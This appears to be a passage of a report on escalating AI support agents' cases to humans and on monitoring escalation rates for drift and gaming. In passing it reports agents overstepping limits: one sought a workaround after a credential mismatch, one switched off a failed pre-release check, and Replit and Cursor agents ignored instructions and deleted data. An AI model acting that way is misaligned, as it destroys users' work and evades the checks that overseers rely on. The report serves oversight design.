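A support desk could make its frustration alert more sensitive. At Alibaba, the 954 chats with an emotional alert already went to workers, so earlier alerts in those chats would add no handoffs, although workers would handle more of each chat. The extra handoffs would come from false alarms. If the alert also went off in a tenth of the 3,874 chats that nobody took over, handoffs would rise 5%, from 7,195 to 7,582. Some of those false alarms might be worthwhile, because customers gave poor ratings to the chats that stayed with the agent.

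People can also watch for customer frustration. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers who only supervised might step in sooner. But these workers would spend their days with upset customers and could lose touch with ordinary cases. The company would also lose a benefit the experiment found when workers combined supervision with other chats. Those other chats became slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often.

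Counting failed attempts can catch a problem before the customer shows annoyance. Suppose the invented refund agent can never solve 20% of requests of a certain kind, and has a 70% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. Its first attempt works 56% of the time. If that fails, the request is more likely to be one it can't solve, so the second attempt works only 38% of the time. After two failures, the third attempt works 19% of the time, and after three, the fourth works 7% of the time. If the agent hands off only after three failures, some customers sit through a third attempt that will probably fail, so handing off after two may be better.

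A failure counter works only if the system recognises that an attempt has failed. It is also too slow for agents that can do serious damage in one step. The PocketOS agent looked for a workaround after a single credential mismatch, so a rule to escalate after three failures would not have stopped it.

A single obstacle should limit what such agents may do next. An agent could retry the same action or look for information, but it would have to ask before using a new token, acting on a different system or skipping a check. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to release new software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that turned the check off. This rule would have required the agent to ask before using that option.

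A fixed rule for irreversible actions applies even when nothing has gone wrong beforehand. To be reliable, it has to be enforced where the command takes effect, such as in the database or the hosting provider's API, because both Replit's and Cursor's agents ignored written instructions. An enforced rule can also catch a deletion the agent didn't intend, whereas an instruction to ask first doesn't help if the agent doesn't realise it is about to delete something. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a more recent case in which Claude was supposed to update page numbers in some lecture notes and accidentally deleted files. Claude then asked the professor whether he could restore them from Dropbox, which he did.

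Making an action reversible gives people time to respond to a late request. With Railway's 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion himself, since he noticed the loss almost at once. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices within two days, or if the action can't be undone, such as sending an email or publishing private data.

The simplest trigger is a direct request for a person, because the system doesn't have to infer frustration or estimate confidence. The Taobao paper describes no such trigger. But customers may ask for a person before the agent has tried to help. If the refund shop already sends 150 cases a day to its reviewers and 5% of the other 850 customers ask for a person, the reviewers get about 193 cases but have time for only 180. The shop could let the agent make one attempt first, but it shouldn't make customers ask repeatedly, which a company might be tempted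 to do to keep its containment rate high.

Lemkin's instruction to show him every change was also a direct request, made in advance. A coding product could enforce such an instruction with a setting that blocks every change until the user approves it, rather than relying on the model to obey.

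## What does a change in the escalation rate reveal?

A company learns of a handoff within seconds but may not learn of an agent's mistake for days, if ever. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain the following week, while one who gets money they weren't owed will probably keep quiet. Operators therefore watch the escalation rate as an early sign that something has changed. Salesforce tracks it in five-minute intervals as one of three core measures of an agent's health, along with errors and response time. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on the rate and similar measures as a baseline.

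The rate also reflects what customers ask, unlike the tests a team writes before launch. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed* points out that a marketing campaign that brings in a new sort of customer may raise the rate while leaving the test scores unchanged. The same post describes companies where only the operations team looks at the rate, to plan staffing. There, a 30% rise in a week looks like a shortage of reviewers, even if a problem with the agent caused it.

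### What can move the rate?

Different events can raise the escalation rate by the same amount. A company can often tell them apart if it records the type of case, the trigger and the agent's version for each escalation.

| Cause | What the records show |
|---|---|
| A new kind of case, such as requests about a new product | The rise is in one type of case and affects every version |
| A changed model or prompt | The rise begins with the new version and usually affects many types of case |
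| A raised threshold | Only low-confidence escalations rise, while the confidence levels themselves stay the same |
| A broken tool | Failed attempts rise suddenly in cases that need the tool |
| Customers learning to ask for a person | Direct requests for a person rise, often gradually |

These patterns can mislead when the mix of cases changes. According to tianpan.co, escalations that a policy requires should stay flat from one release to the next, so a trend in them points to a routing fault. But before Christmas, the refund shop may get more requests above $300 and send more of them to people, even though its routing works correctly.

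Breakdowns also reveal changes that are hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's 1,000 daily requests concern gift cards, and it normally escalates three of those 20. If it starts escalating 12, the overall rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gift-card rate rises from 15% to 60%. But more charts also produce more false alarms. If each chart produces one false alarm a year, a team with 20 charts gets a false alarm every two or three weeks.

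If a company launches a new version of its agent on the same day as a sale, its records may not be enough to separate their effects on the escalation rate. The company can avoid this by first sending a random tenth of requests to the new version. Both versions then get the same mix of customers, so any difference between their escalation rates comes from the version or from chance.

A company can also run old requests through each new version. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for example from answering to escalating. This detects changes that offset each other and leave the escalation rate the same. If, out of 1,000 requests, an updated refund agent escalates 50 it used to handle and handles 50 it used to escalate, the rate is still 15%, but 10% of the outcomes have changed. The measure can't show whether the changes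 are improvements. If it counts both "pay" and "refuse" as answers, it also misses refund decisions that change from one to the other.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that different models have widely different escalation thresholds, so deliberately switching models can move the rate sharply, but the company at least knows when it switched. A model can also change without its users knowing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hundreds of online services that provide language models, tracking the probabilities each model gave to the first word fragment of its answer, and found dozens of unexplained shifts. These shifts don't show that the models got worse, but a company that sees its escalation rate move can't assume that the model is the same one it tested.

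Even the same model can behave differently under new settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. Even with the same tasks, changing the temperature (which controls how random the output is) or storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power altered the confidence scores enough to undermine earlier calibration. A version record should therefore include these settings as well as the model's name.

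### A control chart for the refund agent

The refund agent's rate won't be exactly 15% every day, so the shop needs to know how much variation is normal. Factories have long used control charts to judge this. The p chart, which SAS's *PCHART Statement* documents, plots a proportion for each period around a central line, with limits a chosen number of standard errors above and below it.

With an average rate p and n cases a day, the usual three-sigma limits are

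p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the refund agent, the square root is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000), or 1.13 percentage points. The limits are therefore about 11.6% and 18.4%. If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside them by chance about one day in 370.

Now suppose that 100 cases a day move from the very confident group, where the agent is right 98% of the time, to the unsure group, where it is right 80% of the time. This could happen if the shop starts selling a product that the agent has little information about. The agent escalates these cases because its confidence in them is low, so the escalation rate rises to 25% and triggers the alarm on the first day.

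Shorter periods give faster but noisier readings. If requests are evenly spread, six hours contain 250 cases, which gives limits of about 8% and 22%, so a jump to 25% would usually show up. Five minutes contain only three or four cases, so a single escalation would move the rate from zero to 25% or more. Salesforce's five-minute intervals are better suited to a much busier agent, or to detecting a complete breakdown in which every case goes to a person.

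SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* explains that the formula assumes every case in a sample has the same probability of escalation. Suppose the refund agent normally escalates 13% of requests on weekdays and 20% at weekends. Measured against the overall average of 15%, most Saturdays and Sundays would trigger an alarm, so the shop should compare weekends with other weekends.

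Cases can also arrive in clusters. If the agent escalates 60 extra requests about a lost courier van, the rate reaches 19.8%. The alarm correctly flags an unusual day, but the agent has made no mistake.

### Detecting slow changes

Control charts with daily limits are slow to detect small changes because they use only one day's data at a time. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* reports that an ordinary chart takes an average of 44 periods to signal a shift of one standard deviation. In the refund shop, a shift of that size is a rise from 150 escalations a day to about 161, which would take more than six weeks to detect on average.

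A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small excesses. Each day, the shop would subtract about 156 (the normal 150 plus an allowance of half a standard deviation) from the number of escalations and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative. A common choice is to sound the alarm when the total passes five standard deviations, here about 56 cases. At 161 escalations a day, the total grows by five or six a day and reaches 56 after about ten days on average.

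An EWMA chart, which plots a weighted average that favours recent days, takes about as long. Adding rules to an ordinary chart can also cut the delay to ten periods, but JMP warns that this greatly increases false alarms.

Both methods depend on what the shop treats as normal. AWS recommends a rolling baseline, because a fixed one will eventually make every day look abnormal. It suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones. But a rolling baseline can hide the drift it is supposed to reveal, because each update treats recent rates as normal.

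In an example from tianpan.co, the escalation rate rises from 18% to 24% over six weeks, or one point a week. For an agent with 1,000 cases a day, the daily alarm limits would be about 3.6 points either side of the baseline. If the team recalculates the baseline every day from the previous seven days, the current rate is only about half a point above it, and the alarm will probably never go off. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart measured against the original 18% would signal after about two weeks. It is safer to update the baseline only after someone has explained why the rate moved.

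### When confidence stays high and accuracy falls

tianpan.co calls the escalation rate "the most honest signal of agent capability", but an agent escalates for low confidence only when it recognises that it may be wrong. Take the refund shop's change from a 30-day to a 60-day return period, which nobody passed on to the agent. Suppose it cuts accuracy in the very confident group from 98% to 90%. The agent's stated confidence stays the same, so it still escalates 150 cases a day.

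| | Normal day | 100 cases become harder | Return policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Control chart | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Errors in unreviewed decisions | 32 | 30 | 80 |
| Daily cost with a perfect reviewer | $1,880 | $2,200 | $3,800 |

The alarm sounds when the number of unreviewed errors falls slightly, but not when it more than doubles. In the middle column, the agent sends its doubtful cases to people, as it should, but the shop has a workload problem because its three reviewers have time for only 180 of the 250 cases. The policy change costs the shop an extra $1,920 a day, even though it adds no cases to the queue.

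An audit sample can reveal these errors. Suppose the shop checks 50 of the 850 unescalated cases each day. The sample would contain about 13 errors a week before the policy change and about 33 after it. If nothing had changed, the weekly count would rarely exceed 24 by chance, so the shop would probably notice within a week.

At $4 a case, the audit costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, which is as much as the undetected policy change would cost in 38 days. The audit is therefore worth paying for if it shortens such problems by more than 38 days a year in total. The shop can also correct some of the errors the audit finds.

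However, after handling the 150 escalations, the reviewers have time to audit only 30 extra cases a week, not 50. Those 30 would contain about eight errors before the change and 20 after, which is still usually enough to notice the change. Unlike escalations, audits can also wait for a quiet day, because the agent has already acted.

The number of errors found depends on how well auditors check. An auditor who sees the agent's answer and catches only 40% of errors would find about 13 a week after the policy change by checking 50 cases a day, the same number a perfect auditor would have found before it. Auditors should therefore decide each case without seeing the agent's answer. They also need to know the current policy, since an auditor who still applies the 30-day limit will agree with the agent's mistakes.

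### What a falling rate can mean

A falling escalation rate can mean that the agent has improved or that it has become overconfident, as the junior model did in Shaikh's simulation of misleading signals. Suppose a new version of the refund agent stops escalating 50 of the 100 unsure cases, so the rate falls from 15% to 10%. If the agent is now right on 98% of those 50, unreviewed errors rise only from 32 to 33 a day and the total cost falls from $1,880 to $1,720. If it is still right on only 80%, unreviewed errors rise to 42 and the total cost rises to $2,080.

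It would be hard to tell these cases apart with the ordinary audit, which would find about 13 errors a week in one and 16 in the other. A better check, which costs $200, is to run the old version alongside the new one for a day and review the 50 requests that only the old version would have escalated. The reviewer should find about one error if the agent has improved and about ten if it hasn't.

The rate can also fall because cases got easier, a link to human support broke, or managers pushed it down to meet a target. As with a rise, breaking the rate down by trigger helps identify the cause. If direct requests for a person suddenly drop to zero, the button for making them has probably stopped working.

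### Can confidence reveal errors without the right answers?

Researchers who study this problem call the right answers labels, and they have tried for years to detect falling accuracy without them. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, explain the basic limit. Write x for a case and y for its right answer. The probability of seeing both is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

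where P(x) describes which cases arrive and P(y | x) describes the right answer to a given case. Without labels, a company can detect a change in P(x) but not a change that affects only P(y | x). A new product changes the cases the refund agent gets. A longer return period changes the right answers, while the customers' messages may look the same as before.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out a model's accuracy on new cases without assuming something about what kind of change has occurred, even if they know every old case, its correct answer and which new cases arrive. Suppose twice as many customers claim that their parcel arrived damaged. The messages alone don't show whether the courier has become careless or customers have learned that this claim gets them a refund. The agent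 should keep paying such claims in the first case and refuse more of them in the second.

Some assumptions work well in practice, though. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, resembles an escalation rate:

1. Take past cases with known answers, and calculate the model's error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of past cases below it equals that error rate.
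3. Count the share of new cases below the same threshold, and use it as the estimate of the new error rate.

The refund agent's own decisions are wrong in 7.2% of cases, so the threshold would be set so that 72 of every 1,000 past cases fall below it. This requires finer confidence levels than the example's four groups. If 110 of the next 1,000 cases fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 11%.

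In most of the paper's tests, the estimates were off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. These tests mainly used images, with changes such as blurring or a new source of photographs. When the new images showed unfamiliar varieties within known categories, even the best version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points.

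An error of five points would be too large for the refund shop, because the policy change raises the share of wrong decisions before review by 4.8 points, from 7.2% to 12%. The method would also fail to detect any of this increase, because the agent's confidence did not change.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting a rise in a model's errors without estimating its exact size. A second model predicts how wrong the first one will be, and an alarm sounds if the share of cases with a high predicted error rises well above its starting level. In tests with artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false.

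The method did less well on natural changes. The researchers trained models on 2014 US census data from individual states to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and to data up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, with about 2% false alarms. It may have missed the rest because the same job pays differently in different places, which changes the right answers.

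Counting high-risk cases still worked much better than averaging the predicted errors, which detected only 1% of the harmful census changes. That is some support for monitoring the escalation rate, which is also a share of cases, instead of an agent's average confidence. But the guarantee against false alarms assumes that correct decisions with a high predicted error don't become more common, and a company can't verify this without labels.

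The evidence from security software is less encouraging, because malware changes over time. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) tested programs that classify software as harmful or harmless and reject uncertain cases. It found that rejecting cases by probability alone barely improved the remaining decisions in the first year, and that results became more volatile as the malware changed further.

### Do language models' confidence scores hold up?

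Much of this research used image classifiers or models trained on tables of data. With language models, the format of the output can also inflate the confidence score. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a model that picks out names in financial text and returns them in a fixed data format. On tweets, the average probability across its whole output stayed above 0.9 even when the answer was wrong. Most of the output was brackets and field names, which the model could predict with near certainty regardless of the text.

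The probability of the extracted words alone was more useful. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that writes commands or form entries may have the same problem, so a company should check which words its confidence score covers.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of predicting whether a small language model will answer correctly. One is to train a separate estimator on past questions, and the other is to use the average probability the model assigned to the words in its answer. The two methods did about equally well on familiar questions, but the trained estimators did substantially worse when the questions changed, because they had learned which kinds of question used to be easy. Amoukou and colleagues' method also relies on a trained estimator, so its results may not carry over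 to a language-model agent.

### Using a few checked cases

Confidence alone can't reveal a change in the right answers, so newer methods combine it with a small number of human checks. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes testing first without labels and requesting labels only when that test raises an alarm, because label-free detectors often mistake noise for drift. In the refund shop, a rise in the escalation rate could trigger a larger audit. This saves work, but the policy change gives no first alarm, so the shop still needs some audits when the escalation rate hasn't risen.

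A second model can make each audit more informative. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge many unchecked cases and a few human labels to correct the model's bias. Suppose the model marks 5% of the refund agent's unaudited decisions as wrong. It marks 4% of the audited decisions as wrong, while people mark 9%. The model appears to understate the error rate by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unaudited decisions is 10%.

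One test of the combined method used a small language model answering questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. After harder questions were introduced, the true error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With a stronger judging model, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method gave an alarm at about step 760 and labels alone at about 800, while a monitor with no labels never gave one.

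The second model therefore saves some time, but the method relies mostly on the human labels. The language-model test also made the questions harder without changing the right answers, so it didn't reproduce the refund shop's policy change. The human labels should still reveal such a change, since the method doesn't assume a particular kind of drift.

Using a model as a judge creates another uncertainty, because the judge can drift too. If its scores fall, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two by sending a sample of cases to a stronger evaluator. In one difficult test, this method missed the drift in 2% of runs when it checked every case, in 28% when it checked a fixed 30% of cases, and in half when it checked 20%. A company that reduces these checks to save money is therefore likely to find problems later or miss them.

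### Evidence from agents in use

Published support for using the escalation rate as an early warning in real agent products appears to come mostly from practitioner guidance. AWS and tianpan.co both recommend watching for gradual changes, and tianpan.co suggests checking a six-hour window for sudden faults and a seven-day window for slow ones. Neither reports how often a change in the rate came before a rise in errors, or how often errors rose without such a change.

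The vendor Prefactor repeats a more specific claim about a related measure, the share of an agent's outputs that people override. It says a rise from 5% to 12% over two weeks reliably predicts a quality incident in the following week. The claim is hard to judge without knowing how many systems it covers and how often no incident followed the same rise.

Research on agents doesn't yet show whether a change in the escalation rate gives early warning of a rise in errors. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before an agent's behaviour detectably drifts, but this figure comes from 847 simulated workflows. A company with several months of escalation rates and audit results could test the early-warning claim by counting how many rises in audited errors followed a change in the rate and how many came while the rate was steady.

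## Why is a low escalation rate a misleading target?

A company that already charts its escalation rate can easily turn it into a target, for instance by asking the refund agent's team to cut it from 15% to 5%. Wanting a lower rate is reasonable, because reviewers' time can be an agent's largest running cost and an improved agent can escalate less without making more errors.

The figure cited in The Business Times, that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a bank agent's variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). McKinsey gives no sample or method, so the figure is closer to a rule of thumb than to a measurement. It also excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey advises redesigning the work to produce fewer exceptions and simpler reviews.

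McKinsey's breakdown doesn't include the cost of errors. Suppose the model costs the hypothetical refund shop 20 cents a request, or $200 a day. The 150 daily reviews cost $600, which is 75% of the $800 in running costs, the same share as McKinsey's. But the 32 remaining errors cost $1,280, more than the model and the reviewers together. A manager who looks only at running costs will see reviews as the main expense.

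If the manager lowers the threshold so that only the 50 very unsure cases go to a person, the shop saves $400 a day in reviews. The agent then decides the 100 unsure cases alone and gets 20 of them wrong, which costs $800. The shop meets its 5% target but loses a net $400 a day.

That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. With reviewers who catch only 40% of errors, escalating just those 50 cases was the cheapest policy, so a 5% rate can suit one company but not another with an identical agent.

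### When "resolved" has a price

Some vendors charge only for the conversations their agent resolves, so they lose revenue when it escalates. This gives them more reason to make the agent work well than charging for every conversation, which pays the vendor just as much when the agent fails. But the price then depends on how "resolved" is defined, and Zendesk, which sells customer service software, writes that the definition "varies wildly" across the market.

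Fin, a customer service agent, costs $0.99 per outcome, including each resolved conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Fin counts 24 hours of silence as a resolution. It therefore also charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless it detects the frustration and escalates. Fin removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

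Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive, explains the rules to Martin. If a customer has exchanged a few messages with the agent, gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a person, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next.

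Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model check whether the agent solved the problem. If the check passes, Zendesk charges for a "verified" resolution. Otherwise, it labels the conversation "contained" and doesn't charge. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check by a model. These checks should exclude many customers who gave up, but they rely on the text alone, which doesn't show whether a promised refund arrived.

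Suppose the refund shop pays its agent's vendor $0.99 for every request the agent handles without a human reviewer. When the shop cuts escalations from 150 to 50 a day, the vendor earns $99 more per day and the shop is $499 per day worse off. Some of the extra errors are refunds to customers who weren't owed one. Those customers have no reason to complain, so the vendor keeps its fee.

Fin's pricing weakens this incentive for one kind of handoff. Fin also charges $0.99 when the agent completes a procedure that the company designed to end with a person, such as collecting the details of a claim and passing them on. Fin still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person.

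### Lowering the rate without a better agent

A team can lower its escalation rate by making human staff harder to reach. It can remove the button that connects customers to them, or have the agent try again whenever someone asks for a person. Customers who give up then count as contained.

Regulators have objected to chatbots that keep customers from reaching a person. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bank customers can get caught in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a human representative, and that a badly deployed chatbot can put a bank in breach of its legal duties. In the European Union, a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance gives customers a right to human intervention if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before they sign a contract, and in justified cases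 afterwards. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if the agent hasn't made a significant decision about the customer.

The escalation rate can also fall because an agent overstates its confidence. If the refund agent overstated its confidence by 15 points, its rate would fall to 5% with no change to the threshold. Developers who test several versions of an agent and keep the one that escalates least will tend to favour overconfident versions, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone.

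The easiest way to lower the rate is to change what counts as a case. If the refund agent also starts answering 500 questions a day about delivery times, and never needs help with them, its rate falls from 15% to 10%, but reviewers still get the same 150 refund requests. A company could also stop counting some escalations. Salesforce now tracks customers who immediately ask for a person separately from its other handoffs, which helps it see where the agent failed. A company that left those customers out of the rate would report an improvement even though nothing had changed for customers.

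### Klarna's return to human staff

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always talk to a person.

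Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of 700 employees, but it had never stopped using people for customer service. Salesforce misreports this as Klarna replacing 700 employees and then changing its mind. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that at the time of the interview Klarna still outsourced work to "the few thousand human agents" whom Siemiatkowski hoped to replace with his new recruits. The new scheme was a pilot for remote workers. It had two people in it, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian summary of the interview.

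A commentator quoted by CX Dive attributed the change to growing customer frustration with impersonal service. That may be right, but Siemiatkowski's quoted explanation was about cost and quality. He soon clarified his remarks, and *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) presents the change as an adjustment to Klarna's use of AI. In 2026 Siemiatkowski still expected the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

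Klarna's chief executive believed the company had put too much weight on cost. His quoted remarks don't include an escalation rate or an error rate, so they can't show how far quality fell or whether too few handoffs caused the decline.

### Commonwealth Bank's job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, claiming that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

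In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised to the staff. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank did not say in that statement that the bot had failed or that calls had increased. The account of rising calls comes from the union, which relied on reports from its members, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

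Even if the bank's figure was right, it was weak support for the cuts. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. Unless the calls were very long or many of the jobs were part-time, that drop would not free 45 people. The bank also wanted the bot to take simple requests and leave complicated ones to staff. If it did, the calls that disappeared were probably shorter than average, and the workload fell by a smaller percentage than the number of calls.

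### Salesforce's published figures

Salesforce put its own agent on its help site in October 2024. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, told VentureBeat that his team had celebrated a handoff rate of only 1%. Then they read the conversations, which he called "terrible". The agent had kept trying to help customers who wanted a person. Salesforce changed its approach, and the rate rose to about 5%. In Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), Slowey gives the rate as 4% and says the company does not aim to lower it.

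This is the clearest of the three cases, because the people who ran the agent investigated a low rate and found bad service. But *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations* reports Slowey as saying that the handoff rate was 26% at launch and that Salesforce had "driven it down" to 5%. The other article presents 5% as a rise. Both accounts could be true if the rate fell from 26% to 1% and then rose to 5%, but neither article mentions the other's starting figure.

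The company's resolution rates are no easier to interpret.

| Conversations or inquiries handled | Resolved by the agent | Handed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500,000 | 84% | 4% |
| Over 1 million | 84–85% | 4–5% |
| 2.6 million | 63% | Not given |
| 4.3 million | 70% | Not given |
| Over 5 million | 63% | Not given |

In the first row, 12% of conversations were neither resolved nor handed over. But Salesforce's list of support metrics defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff, which would make the resolution rate 96%. The reported 84% must be based on a different definition or set of conversations. CX Today's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* reports that the 15% of queries that Agentforce doesn't resolve go to a person, about three times the handoff rate that Slowey gave.

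The later fall to 63% could mean that the agent got worse, that customers asked harder questions, or that Salesforce changed what it counts. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* points out that the 70% figure, which Salesforce used to launch its pay-per-resolution product, has no stated time period or independent audit.

Also, not every resolution saves a reviewer or support worker a case. In its first nine months, Salesforce's agent had about a million conversations and resolved roughly 840,000 of them, while support cases fell by 5%. Salesforce says it gets around two million support requests a year, so a 5% fall over nine months is about 75,000 cases, or one for every 11 resolutions. This is a rough estimate, since cases might have increased without the agent. Many of the other customers would probably have found an answer on the help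 pages or given up.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had still cut its support staff from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 while customer satisfaction held steady, HR Dive reports. If he is right, letting more customers reach a person did not prevent large savings. However, all of these figures come from Salesforce, which sells the agent.

At Alibaba, people took over in 65% of the chats that the agent handled under supervision. That is about fifteen times Salesforce's rate, but it doesn't mean Alibaba's agent needs help fifteen times as often. Alibaba's figure covers support chats that a worker was already watching and could enter at any time, while Salesforce's covers anyone who types a question into a help site. To compare two rates, a buyer has to know what counts as a case, which cases each company excludes, and whether a customer who tries again counts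 twice.

### A target disables the alarm

The escalation rate also stops working as a warning once people try to control it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

When a new product made 100 more of the refund agent's cases unsure, the control chart showed the escalation rate jump to 25%. If the team had to keep the rate at 15% by adjusting the threshold every day, the agent would escalate the 50 very unsure cases but only half of the 200 unsure ones. The chart would stay flat at 15%, but unreviewed errors would rise to 50 a day, compared with 30 under the fixed threshold, and the total daily cost would be $2,600 instead of $2,200.

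A company may have to limit escalations because its reviewers can't take more cases. It can still get the warning that a rise in escalations would give if it also records how many cases the old threshold would have escalated. On this day, that number would rise from 150 to 250, even though reviewers still see only 150.

### What to report beside the rate

The escalation rate is more useful alongside measures that worsen when a company escalates too little. These are the refund shop's figures with a perfect reviewer, before and after the shop cuts escalations to meet the target.

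| Daily measure | 150 escalations | 50 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 15% | 5% |
| Escalations where the reviewer changed the outcome | 40 of 150 (27%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Errors among unescalated cases | 32 of 850 (3.8%) | 52 of 950 (5.5%) |
| Cost of reviews and errors | $1,880 | $2,280 |

Of the first three measures, only the error rate among unescalated cases gets worse, and the shop can estimate it from an audit sample. The share of changed outcomes rises, so a manager could easily believe the shop is now making better use of its reviewers.

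The share of cases that reviewers correct is more informative for cases just below the threshold. By the cost rule, the shop's reviews are worth their cost if reviewers correct at least 10% of cases, and they correct 20% of the unsure group. The shop doesn't need a separate estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch, because this share counts only the errors they correct, but it does need to check that the changes are improvements. A low share is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, and planted test cases can help interpret it.

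Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times that banks need evidence of where human intervention changes proposed actions and where it only adds delay. Tian Pan, in *Defining Escalation Criteria That Actually Work in Human-AI Teams*, recommends tracking "unnecessary" escalations as well and claims, without giving a source, that teams typically find 20 to 40% of escalations unnecessary. This measure can mislead, since 73% of the refund shop's escalations look unnecessary in hindsight even under its cheapest policy.

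Repeat contacts can reveal customers who were wrongly counted as helped. The company has to match these contacts by customer and problem across every channel, because someone who gives up on a chat may phone the next day. Fin's rule for removing a charge applies when customers return to the same conversation, so it could miss that phone call. The company also has to compare the repeat-contact rate with the rate for similar cases that people handled. At Taobao, customers came back within seven days after 43% of chats, so a high rate alone doesn't show that an agent is failing. The rate also leaves out customers who give up for good. To find them, the company could contact a random sample of the customers who stopped replying. It could also report customer-confirmed resolutions separately from assumed ones.

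The company should measure waiting time from the customer's first message until a person replies. Measuring from the handoff leaves out the time the customer spent with an agent that couldn't help, and that time grows when a team tries to avoid escalating. The company should also report the wait times for the tenth of customers with the longest waits, because an average can hide them. If 135 customers wait five minutes and 15 wait three hours, the average is 22.5 minutes.
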